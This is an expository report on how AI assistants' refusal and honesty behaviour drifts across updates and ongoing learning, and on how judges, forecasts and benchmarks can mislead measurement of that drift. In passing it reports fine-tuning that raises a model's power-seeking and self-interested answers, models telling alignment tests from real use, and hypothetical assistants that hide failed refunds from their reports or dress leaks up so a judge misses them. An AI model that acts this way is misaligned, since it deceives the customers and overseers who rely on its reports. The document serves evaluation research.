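| Model | 25% harmful | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not run | not run | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

At 75% harmful with reasoning on, any undetected change in Qwen's self-interest is under 3 points, leaving aside differences between servers. But this bound applies only to the setting tested, and the same weights score 30 points worse with reasoning off. At 25% harmful with reasoning off, the fall of 4.7 points is not statistically significant, but the test can't rule out a fall of 9 points.

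Other measurements support the view that training had changed the model all along. Kaplan also measured Qwen's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a prompt. At 75% harmful, a reading associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, and so had the answers with reasoning off. But the reading is not a reliable warning sign by itself, because training on correct advice moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did, without making Qwen's answers on self-interest worse.

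Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run at 75% harmful, the fall was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it (about 200 words). The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Kaplan hasn't tested this by training on examples that include reasoning, but it seems likelier than Qwen planning something harmful and then covering it up, since harmful reasoning was followed by an acceptable answer in under 2% of replies.

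The result also depended on how Kaplan handled unfinished answers. In the main experiments, if Qwen ran out of tokens before answering, he discarded the attempt and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, he could detect a fall of about 4 points at 75% harmful. The drift may have been greater in the attempts with the longest reasoning, so discarding them would have made the model look better.

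Most of the harmful shares have only one training run each, and drift may be easier to detect in larger models. Still, if a plan specifies "98% refusals" without the reasoning setting and the rule for unfinished answers, two measurements of the same weights could differ by 30 points.

### The same protocol, a month apart

Statistics can show that two sets of results differ without showing what caused the difference. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) studied a software agent that adapts to the preferences of an AI judge. The agent chose among 11 prompting methods, such as asking for a step-by-step solution. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each answer with one from a fixed method, and the agent became more likely to choose methods that won. Liu measured how much the preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another.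 Zero means no carry-over, and Liu called anything above 0.5 strong.

In May 2026, eight runs using text tasks first averaged 1.18, and none was below 0.7. In June, Liu repeated the protocol with the same dated model name, and all eight runs gave exactly zero. Liu concluded that a silent update to GPT-4o was the only plausible explanation.

The difference is far too large to be chance, but the explanation is doubtful. Liu reached GPT-4o through a third-party service. On 27 June, reruns on the same named snapshot through another third-party service again showed strong carry-over, with averages around 1 and no zeros. If OpenAI had changed the model, it would have had to change it back within weeks.

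The exact zeros are suspicious as well. The agent picks its approaches at random, so its preferences should differ slightly from run to run even if the judge favours no approach. A technical fault that kept GPT-4o's verdicts from reaching the agent would leave the preferences at their starting values and produce exactly zero every time. In a separate test with GPT-4o, Liu also got zeros and discarded them as a data artefact.

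More runs in June would not have shown whether the model had really changed, because they would all have gone through the same service and shared any fault in it. Liu's sixteen runs are therefore two batches, not sixteen independent runs, when used to compare the months. Testing a second model through the same service in both months would have helped, as GPT-4o did when Kirgis and colleagues found their reversal in GPT-5.

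### When does a judge's bias cancel?

Kaplan argues that a judge used to detect drift need not be better than the model it grades, because any blind spots the judge has both before and after an update cancel out in the comparison. Jiapeng Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, works out when this is true.

Suppose the assistant's true refusal rate is p. The judge recognises a share h of the real refusals, and wrongly labels a share f of the other answers as refusals. The rate it reports is

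f + (h − f)p.

If h and f are the same for both versions, the constant bias cancels and the reported change has the right sign, but the judge's mistakes shrink it to (h − f) times the true change. With h at 95% and f at 10%, a true fall from 97% to 93% shows up as a fall of 3.4 points instead of 4.

Now suppose version 2 has learned to open every answer with a sentence about how seriously it takes privacy, even when it goes on to give out the data. The judge might mistake 60% of the answers that give out data for refusals, instead of 10%. It would then report about 92.5% for both versions, and its results would not show the fall. The same judge would have a different error rate because it is grading a different kind of answer.

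Li had three fixed AI judges assess 20 pairs of successive coding agents on 250 software problems, and checked their verdicts against the projects' own tests. In 32 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In simulations of a judge whose errors depended only on the problem and on whether the solution worked, about 1% of comparisons showed such a difference. The judges also accepted failed solutions from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half on the same problems.

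In software tests, one change to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Two of the judges found improvements of 8.0 and 9.6 points. Overall, the judges found eight improvements that the tests did not confirm and missed three that the tests detected. When both showed a significant change, the direction was always the same. The tests are also imperfect, since they can pass a bad solution or fail a good one.

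Kaplan's null test compares two samples from the same model, so the judge grades the same kind of answer both times. The test can't show whether the judge's errors still cancel when an update changes the style of the answers. This weakens Kaplan's claim that the test shows directly that the errors cancel.

The company also can't safely correct version 2's score using the judge's error rates from version 1. In Li's data, this raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The correction divides by h − f, which also magnifies any part of the error that is new. A safer method is to have people label both versions' answers to the same sample of requests. Adding the judge's verdicts saves little of this work, since with 80 labelled tasks they made the confidence interval only 5% narrower.

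### When the judge or the answer key changes

The judge is usually a commercial model too, so its provider may update it. Yitao Li's remedy is to have the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. Changes to the assistant can't affect these answers, so if their scores move, the judge has changed.

Li tried this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The new judge was more lenient on most measures, by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 labelled answers and one rescored for every five new items, the monitor detected the change in all 60 simulated series of assistant replies and in 50 of 60 series of summaries. With 50 labelled answers and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 series of each type. Changing the judge's instructions had a larger effect than changing the model. When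 Li told the original judge to be stricter, its overall scores for summaries fell by 0.23.

Jiapeng Li points out that stable scores on old answers don't show that the judge is right about new ones. The privacy sentence in version 2 would make the judge score wrongly without affecting the labelled answers. Running the judge several times doesn't help much with bias either. In the study of emotional support, Huang and colleagues found about 15 times as much disagreement between different judges as between repeated runs of one judge.

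People's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They used only pairs of models whose versions never changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes in which people judged both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so changes in who voted can't fully explain the increase.

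Relative judgements were steadier than absolute ratings. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift in absolute ratings by using votes from the same month on other unchanged models as a reference. If the support company asks reviewers to rate politeness every year, it should mix in some of version 1's old answers without identifying them.

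Changing the answer key or the decision threshold can alter a comparison even when every answer stays the same. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) rescored the stored outputs of two systems that extract facts from documents. On one measure, the first system was clearly ahead under the original answer key, but under a corrected key the second was ahead by a margin too small to distinguish from a tie. Ten of the 13 ranking reversals they recorded came from changing the decision threshold, the level of confidence at which a system's guess counts as a "yes". A support company whose judge gives a probability of refusal must also choose a threshold, and raising it from 50% to 70% could lower the measured refusal rate even if the assistant hasn't changed.

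Lu and colleagues could separate these effects because they had kept the outputs. Kaplan also kept every reply, and later had a second judge grade many of them from 1 to 7. The second judge confirmed the main differences on self-interest, but it also missed the change in Qwen at 75% harmful with reasoning on. Those replies no longer showed the change, and only asking the questions again with reasoning off could reveal it.

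## Can the path of behaviour be forecast?

The support company can find out how an update has changed its assistant by running the old and new versions on the same requests. A plan also needs figures for versions that don't exist yet and, if the assistant has a memory, for the weeks after each release.

Memory and new releases pose separate forecasting problems. Memory changes each customer's copy gradually, while a release replaces the whole model at once, after training the company usually knows little about.

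### Rehearsals in a sandbox

For gradual change, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting many copies of a system learn before release in a controlled environment, which they call a trajectory elicitation sandbox. Each copy goes through a long series of sessions, receiving feedback and updating its memory or weights as it would in real use. Evaluators can script the inputs, have simulated users react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next step, such as which tool to use. At regular intervals, they switch off each copy's learning and test its capabilities and propensities.

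Suppose the support company ran 500 copies of version 2 through a simulated year and tested their refusals every month. All 500 would start at 93%. Most might stay close to that figure while a few fell below 80%. The company could then estimate how often ordinary use weakens refusals, and look at what had happened in the simulation to those few.

The other half of the proposal is a predictive monitor, a model trained on the sandbox records. Each training example combines a copy's state at one moment, the inputs it received next and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. Once the product is in use, the monitor would forecast how a customer's copy will behave, ideally early enough for the company to step in. Its probabilities should be reliable, so that if it gives a 20% chance that the refusal rate will fall below 90%, that happens in about a fifth of such cases. It should also raise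 a warning when a copy becomes hard to predict or when the copy's inputs look like an attack.

Pacchiardi and colleagues present only a design and report no results from a working sandbox. The nearest precedent they cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within a single conversation.

To forecast next month's behaviour, the monitor has to guess what customers will ask, which depends partly on how the assistant answers them. Simulated customers may differ from real ones, and a system that recognises the sandbox may behave differently there. The monitor can also forecast only what the evaluators chose to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a case in which rewarding a model for a "Nerdy" personality made it talk about goblins more often, a change that a plan probably wouldn't have included a target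 for.

### How fast do errors grow?

A predictive monitor relies on similar states leading to similar futures. In chaotic systems they don't, because tiny differences grow exponentially. Meteorologists understand the equations of the atmosphere well, yet their forecasts fail beyond a certain range because they can't measure its present state exactly. Pacchiardi and colleagues think AI systems that learn could also be chaotic, since the operations that combine words, manage memory and adjust weights are highly non-linear. Randomness in the system wouldn't prevent chaos. Users who react to the system could steady it or make it more erratic.

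A short calculation gives a sense of what this would mean for a plan. Suppose a forecast starts with an error d, and the error grows at a rate L per session. After t sessions the error is

d · e^(Lt).

The forecast stops being useful when this reaches D, the largest error the company will tolerate. Setting d · e^(Lt) = D and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

t = ln(D/d) / L.

Suppose the refusal rate is measured with a starting error of 0.001 (0.1 percentage points) and the tolerated error is 0.1 (10 points). If the error growth rate L is 0.5 per session, errors grow by about 65% each session and the forecast horizon is ln(100)/0.5, or about 9 sessions. Making the initial measurement ten times more precise extends the horizon by only about 5 sessions, to about 14.

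Forecasting those extra sessions would take a lot of testing. At a refusal rate of 95%, the company would need about 47,500 independent test requests to reduce the standard error to 0.001, and 4.75 million to reduce it to 0.0001. With a more realistic 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 0.007 and the horizon is only 5 sessions. Halving the growth rate would double these horizons without extra testing.

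The figures are illustrative, because no one has established such a growth rate for deployed models. The formula also applies only while the error is small, since a refusal rate can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

The comparison with weather is imperfect too, because a company that runs its own assistant can copy the weights and memory exactly, which no meteorologist can do with the atmosphere. But the company still doesn't know what customers will type or which words the model will produce. Each session adds new uncertainty of this kind, which limits how much an exact copy of today's state helps with forecasting.

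The average behaviour of thousands of copies may be predictable even if the path of a single copy is not, just as the climate is easier to forecast than the weather on a given day. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a random system can settle into stable long-run statistics, but that evaluators can't use this to predict its behaviour by a particular date. An average would be enough for a company-wide refusal target, but it would be of little help to a customer whose own assistant has started giving out account data.

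### More than one place to settle

Some systems settle into one of several stable states, called attractors, depending on where they start. The standard example is a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that can store several patterns. If it starts from a distorted version of one pattern, it moves towards that pattern and stays there. Someone who always started it near the same pattern would never discover the others.

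An assistant with a memory could behave similarly. If it makes an exception for one caller and stores the case, it may retrieve that case next time and make another exception, which it also stores. Another copy might begin with a few strict decisions and remain strict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that long conversations can also lock in a way of behaving, and that users can strengthen the effect by rewarding the answers they like. All 500 copies in the sandbox could settle into good behaviour even though some rare series of requests would lead to a different result.

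Sensitivity to small differences and the existence of multiple attractors are both easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two almost identical copies that end up far apart are evidence of sensitivity, and a single copy that settles somewhere new reveals another attractor. To rule out either one, evaluators would have to know about every state the system could reach, including states that arise only in real use. Attackers can also deliberately search for states the evaluators missed.

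The first half of this argument slightly overstates how easy demonstration is. Two copies of a language model diverge somewhat just because they choose words at random. So evaluators would need to compare nearly identical pairs with identical ones, much as a null test compares a model with itself.

Despite the second half, the sandbox is still useful, because evaluators can put an upper limit on a risk without ruling it out. If none of the 500 copies goes wrong, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% would do so under the same simulated conditions. If the rate were higher, the chance of all 500 behaving well would be less than 5%. But with 100,000 customers, 0.6% is still 600 failing assistants, and the limit doesn't cover attackers or customers who behave differently from the simulated ones.

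### Remedies and objections

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider how severe both obstacles are to be an open empirical question. They want evaluators to start by testing how well monitors can forecast current systems, which already learn from their context and from stored memories. Developers could then favour ways of learning that are easier to predict. One example is a contractive update rule, which moves different states closer together over time, so L in the formula above would be negative and errors would shrink.

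Making a system more predictable in one respect can make it less predictable in another. A system that seeks novelty is more sensitive to small differences, but explores states that evaluators might otherwise miss. One that tries to minimise surprise is steadier, but may get stuck in a bad attractor. Adopting any of these designs would also be voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that market pressure would persuade every developer to do so.

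One of the alternative views they answer is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They accept that this may be true and say only experiments can settle it. This is a large concession because, if the view is true, long-range forecasts would fail, although evaluators could still watch systems and intervene.

Others argue that output filters are enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that filters may miss newly learned behaviour or catch it too late. Their reply is convincing for subtle changes such as growing flattery, but less so for the support assistant, because a filter that blocks account numbers for unverified callers works whatever the assistant has learned. Pacchiardi and colleagues do accept filters for features that learning doesn't affect.

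A further objection is that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and trial fine-tuning already explore what a system might become. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these methods ignore what a particular copy experiences after release. They also argue that evaluators cannot simply borrow the older practice of testing a learning system after every step, because it suits only systems with a few well-defined tasks. Some people point out that users already build agents that nobody could have tested in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as another reason to study trajectories, since these agents also learn from their context.

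### Which answers will an update spoil?

That proposal does not cover new releases. The company would most like to know which requests version 3 will handle worse than version 2. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied this problem for multiple-choice, mathematics and programming questions in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They compared old and new models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights, in five updates from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They looked for signals that identify the questions the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

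Most of these signals can't be measured until the new model exists. Examples are the model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities the two versions give to the same text. Such signals can help a company decide which answers to check after an update, but not what to write in a plan months earlier.

The old model's confidence can be measured before an update. Sheng and Lu tested how often the old model had been less confident on a question the updated model newly failed than on one it still got right. Guessing would score 50%. Confidence scored 74% to 84% on a multiple-choice test, depending on the update, but only 54% to 68% on school mathematics and 44% to 64% on one of the programming tests. Low confidence is therefore a reasonable guide to which questions an updated model will newly fail in multiple-choice tests, but a poor one in programming.

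Sheng and Lu also looked at a much larger update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The score on the same multiple-choice test was only 30%, so the new model tended to fail questions the old one had been confident about. The estimate is imprecise because Llama 2 got few questions right. Still, it suggests that the signal may be unreliable for large updates, where a forecast would be most valuable.

Having the new model helps less than one might expect. When Sheng and Lu considered only questions that the old version had got right, the new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% on the multiple-choice test. The score fell to between 59% and 63% without that information, which a company often lacks, probably because low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. No signal was best for every task or update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

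Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model recovered 29% of the newly failed questions in one programming test and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. It brought no clear net gain in two other examples, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. None of this work involved refusals, so it is not yet known whether the requests that version 2 only just refuses are the ones version 3 will answer.

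### Learning to forecast a model

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) trained models to predict how another model will behave, as an alternative to reading its reasoning. From a single run of that model, each "behaviour forecaster" predicts either how likely the model is to repeat its answer if asked again, or how much the answer would change if part of the prompt were missing.

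The training data came from running the target model ten times on each prompt and ten more times on each version with a part removed. The forecaster started as a copy of the target model and learned to predict these results from a single run. For Qwen3.5-2B, the forecaster's ranking of answers by repeatability had a correlation of 0.74 with the true ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two far larger models that read the same reasoning without special training, reached 0.22 and 0.27. The reasoning evidently contains information about future answers that models fail to extract without special training.

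The forecasters were much weaker on unfamiliar questions. In a second set of experiments, with OLMo-3-7B-Think as the target, Levy and colleagues trained forecasters on two datasets and tested them on a third. The correlation for repeatability was 0.24, 0.12 or almost exactly zero, depending on which dataset they held out. Brief further training raised these figures to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44.

The support company could use such a forecaster to find borderline requests without running each one ten times. But the company also needs to know how the next model will behave, and the forecaster predicts only what the present model would do if asked again. Levy and colleagues did not test their forecasters on a later version of the model. An update that changes how the model reasons might require new training data for the forecaster, which the company could collect only after receiving the update.

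### Capability trends and their breaks

Overall scores should be easier to forecast than individual answers, because many errors cancel out. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of forecasting the benchmark scores of the best models. They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. This procedure, called backtesting, shows how a method would have performed at the time.

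The most accurate method predicted a model's general ability from its release date, then predicted its benchmark scores from that ability. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points when scores were predicted directly from the date. Errors of this size don't matter much for forecasting whether AI agents will soon handle most programming tasks, but they would make the method useless for predicting whether a refusal rate will be 97% or 98%.

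The forecasts also depended on how testers used the model. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026, agents with a simple set of tools would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a software benchmark, and agents with the best available tools and instructions would solve 87%. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with their simple tools and 62% with the best public ones.

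A trend can also change abruptly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. He wants developers to use the measure to compare models and to "inform shared safety standards" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The record covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022.

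Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures with Tom Cunningham, their colleague at the AI evaluation organisation METR. Two straight lines describe the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the first line nine months past the break would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, whereas the second line gives about 0.12.

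Whether to extend the second line depends on what caused the break. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the delayed improvements all at once. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was catching up, and progress may slow once it has. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, only that alternatives should have to prove better.

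The trend in other measures changed at different times or not at all. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024 onwards) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, began rising roughly twice as fast for OpenAI's best models in 2024, but for Anthropic's only in late 2025. The industry-wide trend hides this difference, which would matter to a company that buys from one developer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that progress sped up around when reasoning models arrived, but a single straight line best fitted its index based on WeirdML, a programming benchmark. WeirdML allows five attempts and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions.

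Even measures covering the same period can show different trends. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two capability measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI. METR researchers hypothesise that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers. Whatever the cause, a correct forecast of loss could have led to a wrong forecast of performance.

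### A scorecard for forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The table shows some of the results. FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of competitive programming problems. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events.

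| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
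| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Apparent solution in September 2026, awaiting formal validation |

The errors in the table are all underestimates. If forecasters had merely been unlucky, some would have guessed too high. Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. However, he and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about AI.

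Todd also mistakenly treated equal changes in percentage points as equal progress, an error that matters to anyone planning a refusal rate. On the S-shaped curve that links ability to test scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, since each roughly doubles the odds of success. Near the top of the curve, the same progress adds fewer percentage points. The support company's planned refusal rates of 95%, 97% and 98% would multiply the odds of refusal by about 1.7 and then by 1.5. If the odds grew by a factor of 1.5 again, version 4's refusal rate would be about 98.7%.

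Forecasts can be too low for benchmarks and still be too high for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete with an 80% success rate. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Todd and Naam can both be right, because models may improve quickly on well-defined tests and more slowly on messy work. The support company faces the same gap, since its customers won't word their requests like the ones in its test.

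### Do propensities follow trends?

The regular trends in these studies concern what models can do. Pretraining loss reveals especially little about what they tend to do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that it doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches a model to be honest and harmless, among other things. He says loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Loss can't be used to predict how often the finished assistant will refuse to read out someone's billing address.

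There is also reason to expect propensities to change less regularly than capabilities. Developers nearly always want more capability, so successive updates push it in the same direction. They may reverse a change to a propensity when users complain, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's warmth in 2025. Greater capability also does not necessarily lead to better behaviour. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4.1 at identifying when not to give advice.

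Some propensities may still show steady trends. If a developer wants fewer leaks of personal data in every version and users never complain, the leak rate might fall by a similar proportion with each update. Refusal rates could show a similar trend for clearly improper requests, but probably not for ambiguous ones, because each change that protects one customer's data may inconvenience another customer.

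Any such trend is harder to trust because models may detect that they are being tested. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A steady fall in measured misbehaviour could therefore mean that models behave better or that they detect the tests more often. This is less of a problem for rising capability scores, since a model that detects a test still has to solve the problem.

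Researchers could test whether behaviour can be forecast by backtesting predictions of propensities, as Pimpale and colleagues did for capabilities. They would run one fixed set of tests on a long series of models with downloadable weights, fit a trend to the earlier releases and use it to predict the later ones. The trend would have to predict better than assuming that each version will behave like the one before. *The Moving Target* tested only three generations in each of its four families. Fitting a line to the first two and predicting the third would give one forecast per family, far too few to judge the method.

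The support company has even less evidence, with two measured versions and a developer that may change its mind. It can use the last measured rate as its central forecast and base the range around it on how much the rate changed in earlier updates. It should also consider what the developer says it will change. Sam Altman's October 2025 promise of a warmer ChatGPT was probably a better guide to the next release's warmth than extrapolating from the previous two releases.

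## Does a target keep its meaning as capability grows?

Suppose the forecasts hold and version 4 of the support assistant refuses 98.7% of the improper requests in the company's test, up from 95% for version 1. Customers' data might still be no safer, because by then the assistant may handle whole cases instead of single questions, have access to more records and be better at recognising a test. The two figures might no longer measure the same thing, even if the company counted every answer correctly.

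### Equal scores and equal behaviour

Two scores are comparable only if the test works in the same way for everyone who takes it. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use Meredith's definition from 1993, under which a test result X is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every amount y of the trait ξ and every group g, where F is the distribution of results. In words, two people with the same amount of the trait should have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. In a plan for an AI system, the trait might be caution with customers' data, and the groups are the system's versions.

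A simple model of a single test item shows how this can fail:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i.

Here α_i is the item's starting level, the loading λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε_i is noise. If the company adds a filter that blocks any message containing an account number, α_i rises for requests that ask for one. The refusal score then goes up even though the assistant is no more careful with addresses or bills.

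Training can have the same effect. MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so fine-tuning a model on legal questions could raise its average without making it more knowledgeable in general. Sühr and colleagues conclude that nobody can take invariance between language models for granted. The same applies to versions of one model, because an update is often further training on data the developer has chosen. If that data resembles the company's test, the refusal score will probably rise by more than the assistant's caution elsewhere.

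There is some direct evidence that invariance fails between models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as stand-ins for people, given each person's demographic details. Depending on the pair of models, 16 to 22 of the items had significantly different loadings. The four models came from different developers, so successive versions from one developer may be more alike.

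A company can't easily run this check on its own versions, because estimating loadings takes many respondents and each version is only one. Pooling hundreds of models is possible, but according to Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the standard statistical methods tend to find one dominant "ability" behind benchmark scores, which appears to be mostly a proxy for model size. Another check compares test-takers of equal overall ability and looks for single items on which they still differ. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that this is hard with translated benchmarks because the language changes how well models do overall, so there is no neutral level at which to match them. An update that changes overall ability creates a similar problem.

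Even calculating a score requires assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that an average treats all questions as equally informative. Under item response theory, which uses the S-shaped curve described earlier, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates because they failed different questions.

### Real change, a moved scale and a new concept

Researchers who study organisations met this problem when they surveyed staff before and after a training programme. In 1976, Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three possible reasons for a change in score, as *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) explains. Alpha change is a real change in behaviour. In beta change, the respondent's scale has shifted, so they might rate the same behaviour 2 the first time and 3 the next. In gamma change, the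 respondent has come to understand the concept differently, as when a course on "peer leadership" changes what managers mean by the phrase.

The distinction also applies to the support assistant's honesty. Suppose the company scores honesty as the share of replies with no false claim about what the assistant has done, such as "I've checked your account" when it hasn't. A rise from 90% to 94% is alpha change if retraining has made such claims rarer and the judge and the definition have stayed the same.

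Beta change would occur if the AI judge became stricter and started to count "I've checked your account" as false whenever the assistant had read only the customer's name. The score might then fall to 86% with no change in the assistant's behaviour. The risk is greater if the company asks the assistant to rate its own honesty, because retraining could change how it uses the scale. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* gives a similar example of a patient who, after therapy, takes "often being unhappy" to mean a different level of unhappiness. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* notes that when people rate themselves, there is no outside standard against which to check the scale.

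Gamma change is likely when the assistant's job grows. Version 1 only answers questions, so avoiding false statements covers most of what people mean by its honesty. Version 4 issues refunds and edits records over hundreds of steps, and people also expect it to report what went wrong. Version 4 could omit every failed refund from its summary and still score 99%, without writing a false sentence.

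Greater knowledge can also change what a target means. When a weak model misstates the refund policy, it probably doesn't know the policy. A stronger model that knows the policy and misstates it anyway is misleading the customer. A test that counts false statements therefore measures mostly knowledge in the weak model and comes closer to measuring honesty in the strong one. The score could improve from version 1 to version 4 only because the assistant knows more.

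Bedeian and colleagues devised a test for beta change. Respondents rate both how things are and how they would like them to be, before and after the programme. The ideal ratings can't reflect real change in the workplace, so a shift in them suggests that the scale has moved. For each respondent, the researcher fits a line

later ideal = a + b × earlier ideal.

If a is 0 and b is 1, the scale has not changed. Suppose a worker's ideals on three questions were 3, 4 and 5 and are now 2, 3 and 4. Then b is 1 and a is −1, so the worker has become one point stricter. A rating of actual conditions that stayed at 3 would hide an improvement, because the earlier 3 corresponds to a 2 on the new scale. If the old and new ideals are only weakly correlated, Bedeian and colleagues suspect gamma change, which no adjustment can correct.

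The method has a weakness, since a worker who now wants less would produce the same line. Evaluators of AI systems can do better by having the judge rescore old answers, as Yitao Li did. Rescoring detects a change in the judge's scale, but someone still has to decide whether honesty should now include reporting failures.

### A test with no room left

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. According to 量子位's Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and solved the one problem no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Epoch AI bases its scores on the 41 problems it keeps private, so 97.6% means 40 correct answers, and a successor can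 gain only one more, however much better it is at mathematics.

The meaning of the score had already changed while scores were rising. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that 12 problems in that tier were corrected and 7 were removed. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83.0% on the revised tier. Plotting 38% and 83.0% on one line would mix progress in mathematics with corrections to the test.

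The same right answer can also reflect different abilities. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

Replacing a saturated test with a harder one can move scores from near 100% to near 0%. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked models to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored 0%. If a developer had planned mathematics scores for successive versions on a saturated test, which barely distinguishes strong models, switching to this one would not have helped, because it barely distinguishes any models. It would also be difficult to put the two tests on one scale, because that requires models that score well away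 from 0% and 100% on both.

Tests of propensities also reach ceilings. If versions 4 and 5 both refuse all 1,000 requests, the company can't tell which is safer, or whether either would keep refusing a more inventive caller.

### New tools and different work

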